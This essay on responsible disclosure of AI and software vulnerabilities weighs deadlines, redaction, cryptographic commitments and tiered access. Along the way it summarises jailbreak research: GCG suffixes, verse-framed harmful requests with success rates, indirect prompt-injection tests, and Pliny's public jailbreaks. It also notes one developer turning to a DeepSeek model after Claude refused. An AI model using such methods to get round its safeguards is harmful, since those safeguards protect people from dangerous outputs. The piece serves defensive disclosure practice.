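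Project Zero is shortening its disclosure period gradually because vendors told it that a sudden change would expose faults they were still repairing. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure* quotes the researcher Marcus Hutchins, who expects software maintainers to "burn out and give up". The backlog is large. Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in open-source software by 2 November and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. Some of the other reports may have been recent, but a strict deadline would still make many unrepaired faults public.

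Anthropic is shortening its disclosure period from 90 days to 30 for serious vulnerabilities and 45 for the rest. Its earlier policy shows why a finder that sets both a deadline for publication and a waiting period after a patch needs to state which takes priority. As VulnCheck pointed out, Anthropic promised to publish details after 90 days or a patch, whichever came first, but said elsewhere that it would generally wait 45 days after a patch.

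Silvanovich's argument about patches applies less to a hosted chat service, because outsiders can't read its repairs. The finder can reasonably wait a few weeks after such a repair before publishing, and use the time to try variants. But even a hosted service can't rely on a long embargo, since someone else may find the same weakness. ITPro quotes Anthropic as saying it sees this more often as models improve.

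A finder can also announce a weakness long before giving any details. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which Project Zero publicly names the vendor, the product and the disclosure deadline within about a week of reporting a fault. CyberScoop reports that Willis described this as an alert that doesn't show attackers how to exploit the fault.

### Evidence without the attack

Redaction is the simplest way to release part of a finding. It works if readers can't easily guess what the finder removed, so it works well for a customer's address but not for the name of a common command.

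Another option is to demonstrate the attack where it can do no harm. The tester could build a mock shop assistant with invented tools and publish an email that fools only that assistant. Carlini and colleagues checked their extraction method on public models, so they could show that it worked without publishing the size of gpt-3.5-turbo. The finder could also publish an input that stopped working after a repair. But an attack on one language model often works on others, so the finder should try the example on current products before publishing it.

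Access on request gives working inputs to people with a good reason to have them. Someone has to judge the requests, and a finder who judges them alone could turn away her critics. Recipients also need to know what they may pass on. The Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that security teams use, has "red" for named recipients only, "amber" for an organisation and those of its clients who need the information, "green" for a trusted community and "clear" for anyone. These labels have no legal force, as an October edition of Hackaday's *This Week In Security* noted after two embargoes failed in a week.

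A closed group can also restrict its findings too tightly. Anthropic gave its Project Glasswing partners access to the Mythos model to look for vulnerabilities, but at first they had to keep their findings within the programme. In May 2026 it let them share findings and code with outsiders, including regulators and open-source maintainers, according to Quartz (2026).

A cryptographic commitment lets a finder prove later what she had found without revealing it now. She puts her transcripts in a file *m*, picks a long random number *r*, and publishes

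*c* = SHA-256(*r* ‖ *m*)

SHA-256 is a standard way to turn any file into a 256-bit fingerprint, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. Nobody can practically work back from *c* to the file. When she later reveals *r* and *m*, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and compare it with *c*. She can't swap in a different file, because there is no known practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint, although there is for MD5.

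The random number *r* protects files whose contents a reader might guess. If *m* contained only the name of one of 500 products, a reader who knew *r* could compute all 500 fingerprints and see which one matched, but this is impossible without *r*.

A commitment proves only that the finder had the file when she published *c*, not that the transcripts are genuine. She could also commit to a hundred guesses and later reveal only the one that turned out to be right, so she should say how many commitments she has made. If she commits to each transcript separately, a reviewer can pick ten at random for her to reveal while the rest stay secret.

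### The two-tier release in *Unvalidated Trust*

In *Unvalidated Trust*, Schwarz (2025) combined several of these methods. He studied 41 ways in which a language model might treat hidden or indirect content as an instruction, and tested most of them. In August and September 2025 he sent text prompts to three commercial models and one he ran offline, usually 50 or 100 times per model for each experiment. Some replies looked like code or plans for harmful acts.

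Anyone can read his protocol, scoring rules, success counts with Wilson intervals, and prompts with the riskiest details removed. The full transcripts go only to the affected providers, for repairs and regression tests, and to reviewers who agree to keep them confidential. In the harmful replies he printed, he replaced system calls, file paths and password locations with neutral placeholders but kept the order of the steps.

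This arrangement gives the providers what they need to reproduce the behaviour. Other readers can check the arithmetic but not whether a reply that counted as a success was dangerous. Schwarz sensibly ran none of the generated code, so the success rates don't show whether it would work. Two people scored at least a fifth of the trials in each experiment, so the scores don't rest entirely on one person's judgement.

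The placeholders probably give less protection than they seem to. Public manuals list system calls, and a coding model could fill in many of them if given the steps in order. The restricted archive also contains a key matching each model to its provider, although the public tables already name the models.

Schwarz writes that a cryptographic commitment to the restricted archive "can be provided" to reviewers and providers. He could easily have printed it in the paper, so that anyone who later gained access could check that the archive hadn't changed. He also says he contacted the providers, but his account of the disclosure includes no dates or replies.

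### Three decisions about jailbreaks

In 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* along with the code for GCG, an automated jailbreak that researchers still use to test defences. They told the companies first and argued that any determined team could have found the method. The code let less skilled people generate new inputs after a company had blocked the ones printed in the paper. Publishing it was still defensible because other researchers could hardly have tested defences properly with a handful of old examples.

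In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) wrote 20 harmful requests as verse and got unsafe answers 62% of the time across 25 models. They published each poem's subject and the attack's success rate on each model, but withheld the poems and printed a harmless verse about baking a cake instead.

Withholding the poems protects people less than it might seem to, because the paper's title reveals the technique. The team also had a language model turn 1,200 requests from a benchmark into verse. These succeeded 43% of the time, compared with 8% for the original wording. But the model that wrote them had five of the withheld poems as examples, so the experiment doesn't show how well someone with only the title would do. *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025) soon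 studied the question in Portuguese. Repeating the original test exactly, however, would require the 20 poems.

Without the poems and answers, readers can't settle some doubts about the results. Bisconti and colleagues say that people checked 5% of the roughly 60,000 outputs, but also that they checked 600, which is about 1%. They put the largest increase from verse at 18 times in one place and three times in another, and their published figures support the larger number for one model. Readers still can't judge how dangerous the "unsafe" answers were. The paper also doesn't mention notifying the nine companies whose models it covers.

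Journalists can also publish what researchers chose to withhold. The Spokesman-Review printed a line of verse from a prompt about a weapon, though it isn't clear whether the line came from one of the 20 poems.

The jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator has often published straight away. Dataconomy's *new openai models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025) reports that he posted a jailbreak of OpenAI's gpt-oss models around the time of their release in August 2025, although OpenAI had just opened a $500,000 challenge for finding new risks in them. In June 2026 he claimed to have bypassed the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) treats the bypass as fact, but VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that Anthropic didn't accept his examples as proof of a real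 jailbreak.

In July 2026 Pliny said he was withholding a universal jailbreak. The claim is unverified but plausible. *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol within hours, though this doesn't show whether Pliny had one.

The withdrawal of Fable 5 gave people who find jailbreaks a new reason to keep quiet, because publishing one might lead to everyone losing access to the model. But keeping a jailbreak secret does little good unless someone who can fix the weakness knows about it. The Spokesman-Review reports that some people hoard jailbreaks so that companies won't close them. Someone in Pliny's position could tell the provider, publish a cryptographic commitment to the prompt, and let an independent tester measure its success rate. Other people would then have reason to believe the claim without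 seeing the prompt.

### What conferences ask of authors

Since 2025, USENIX Security, a leading security conference, has required every paper to discuss ethics. It also expects authors to share their code and data or explain why they can't. Authors who report vulnerabilities must say what they have done or will do about them, such as telling vendors. The verse study has no ethics section and would have needed one to appear there.

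The machine-learning conference NeurIPS requires authors to complete a checklist that asks about harmful effects on society and about safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers for the main language-processing conferences, has a similar checklist that asks whether authors discussed the risks of their work. Authors can address all three points and still have to decide for themselves which parts of an attack to publish.

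### Can a model rebuild what the finder withheld?

Partial release works only if attackers cannot work out the rest. In August 2026 Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the OCaml programming language, reported that his website received probes for a new fault about ten minutes after developers shared a patch for discussion. According to Willison, he also got his own coding agents to find a fault from a slight hint, using a DeepSeek model after Claude Fable refused. The probes suggest that somebody was automatically monitoring public code, but not that an attack would have succeeded.

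The evidence from an accidental disclosure in October is more mixed. The CVE identifiers of two unpublished vulnerabilities in PHP, a language that runs many websites, leaked without any technical details, so PHP's developers released the fix a day early. Calif then mistakenly published a video of its exploit, and copies spread after it deleted the original. Willison quotes the PHP Foundation's view that the video helped other people develop exploits faster. But nine days after the fix, Hackaday reported that outside groups were still struggling to demonstrate a complete attack.

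*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested a GPT-4 agent on 15 known vulnerabilities. The agent exploited 87% of them with the public description and 7% without it. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) built a group of agents that, starting from CVE entries, reproduced 428 of 841 vulnerabilities at an average cost of $2.77 each.

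In the GPT-4 test, success depended mostly on having the description. Withholding only the exploit may therefore protect very little if the finder publishes a good description. But these experiments used ordinary software, and in the larger one the agents could rebuild the vulnerable program and study it. Attackers can't do that with a hosted language service, although many jailbreaks are easy to write once someone knows the idea.

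A finder can test whether her draft reveals enough to rebuild the attack by giving it to a capable model, along with a copy of the vulnerable system, and counting how often the model succeeds. She should use a model that runs on her own computer, because operators of public services may train on what people type. A contributor to a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) raised this risk and asked whether shorter embargoes would reduce it.

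### A procedure for two invented findings

The finder can work through five steps:

1. List the people who could act on a warning and what each of them needs.
2. Ask what attackers would gain that their existing tools don't give them.
3. Test whether a model can rebuild the withheld parts from the draft.
4. Publish the least detail that lets defenders act and reviewers check the claim, and name who gets the rest.
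5. Set a date for each part, and a condition for releasing it early.

Suppose 400 shops have installed an add-on that lets their chat assistants look up orders, and a fault in it lets one customer read another customer's orders. The developer can repair the add-on in 20 days, but each shop has to install the update. The person who found the fault gives a model her short draft announcement and the add-on's public code, and the model finds the fault in 14 of 20 runs. Even a short announcement would help attackers, so she waits for the repair.

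On the day of the update, she publishes the affected versions, how to switch off the add-on, and the mechanism, which attackers could learn from the update anyway. She gives the working message to shops that want to test their repair and publishes it 30 days later. If the developer misses the deadline, she publishes the warning on day 60 without the message, because shops can still protect themselves by switching off the add-on.

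The other finding is a vulnerability that can't be fully fixed. Requests worded in a certain way get a downloadable chat model to give dangerous chemical instructions in 40% of attempts. The developer can train a safer version but can't recall the old one. A chemist privately reviews the answers and concludes they would help an amateur more than a search engine would.

A model that reads a draft explaining the attack's mechanism rebuilds the attack in 17 of 20 runs, but in none of 60 runs when the draft omits the mechanism. By the rule of three (3 divided by the number of runs), the true success rate without the mechanism could still be as high as 5%, which is enough for an attacker who tries many times. Withholding the mechanism may only delay a determined attacker, but it should stop many people who wouldn't bother to search for it.

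| Part | Add-on | Downloadable model |
|---|---|---|
| Existence and affected versions | Public on the day of the update, or on day 60 | Public once the developer has a filter to offer, or on day 60 |
| Success rates | Public with the mechanism | Overall rate public; rates by subject for reviewers only |
| Mechanism | Public on the day of the update | Developer, coordinator and teams that build filters |
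| Example outputs | Invented orders only | Developer and the chemist |
| Working inputs and code | Shops on request, then public after 30 days | Developer and one independent tester; commitment printed in the paper |
| Automated search method | None used | Developer only; review every six months |

The finder should release the mechanism earlier if it becomes public elsewhere, since operators would then need it as much as attackers do. If the chemist had found only what a textbook contains, she could have published the mechanism at the start, because secrecy would have hindered researchers more than it protected anyone.

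Some bad choices show up quickly. If strangers rebuild the attack from the abstract within a day, the finder withheld the wrong part. If attackers use her printed example word for word, she should have replaced it with a harmless one. If operators keep writing to ask what to change, she published too little. A vendor that asks for a second extension without showing a draft repair may care more about delaying publication than fixing the fault. If nobody outside her team has been able to check the success rate after a year, other researchers have little more reason to believe it than to believe Pliny's withheld jailbreak.
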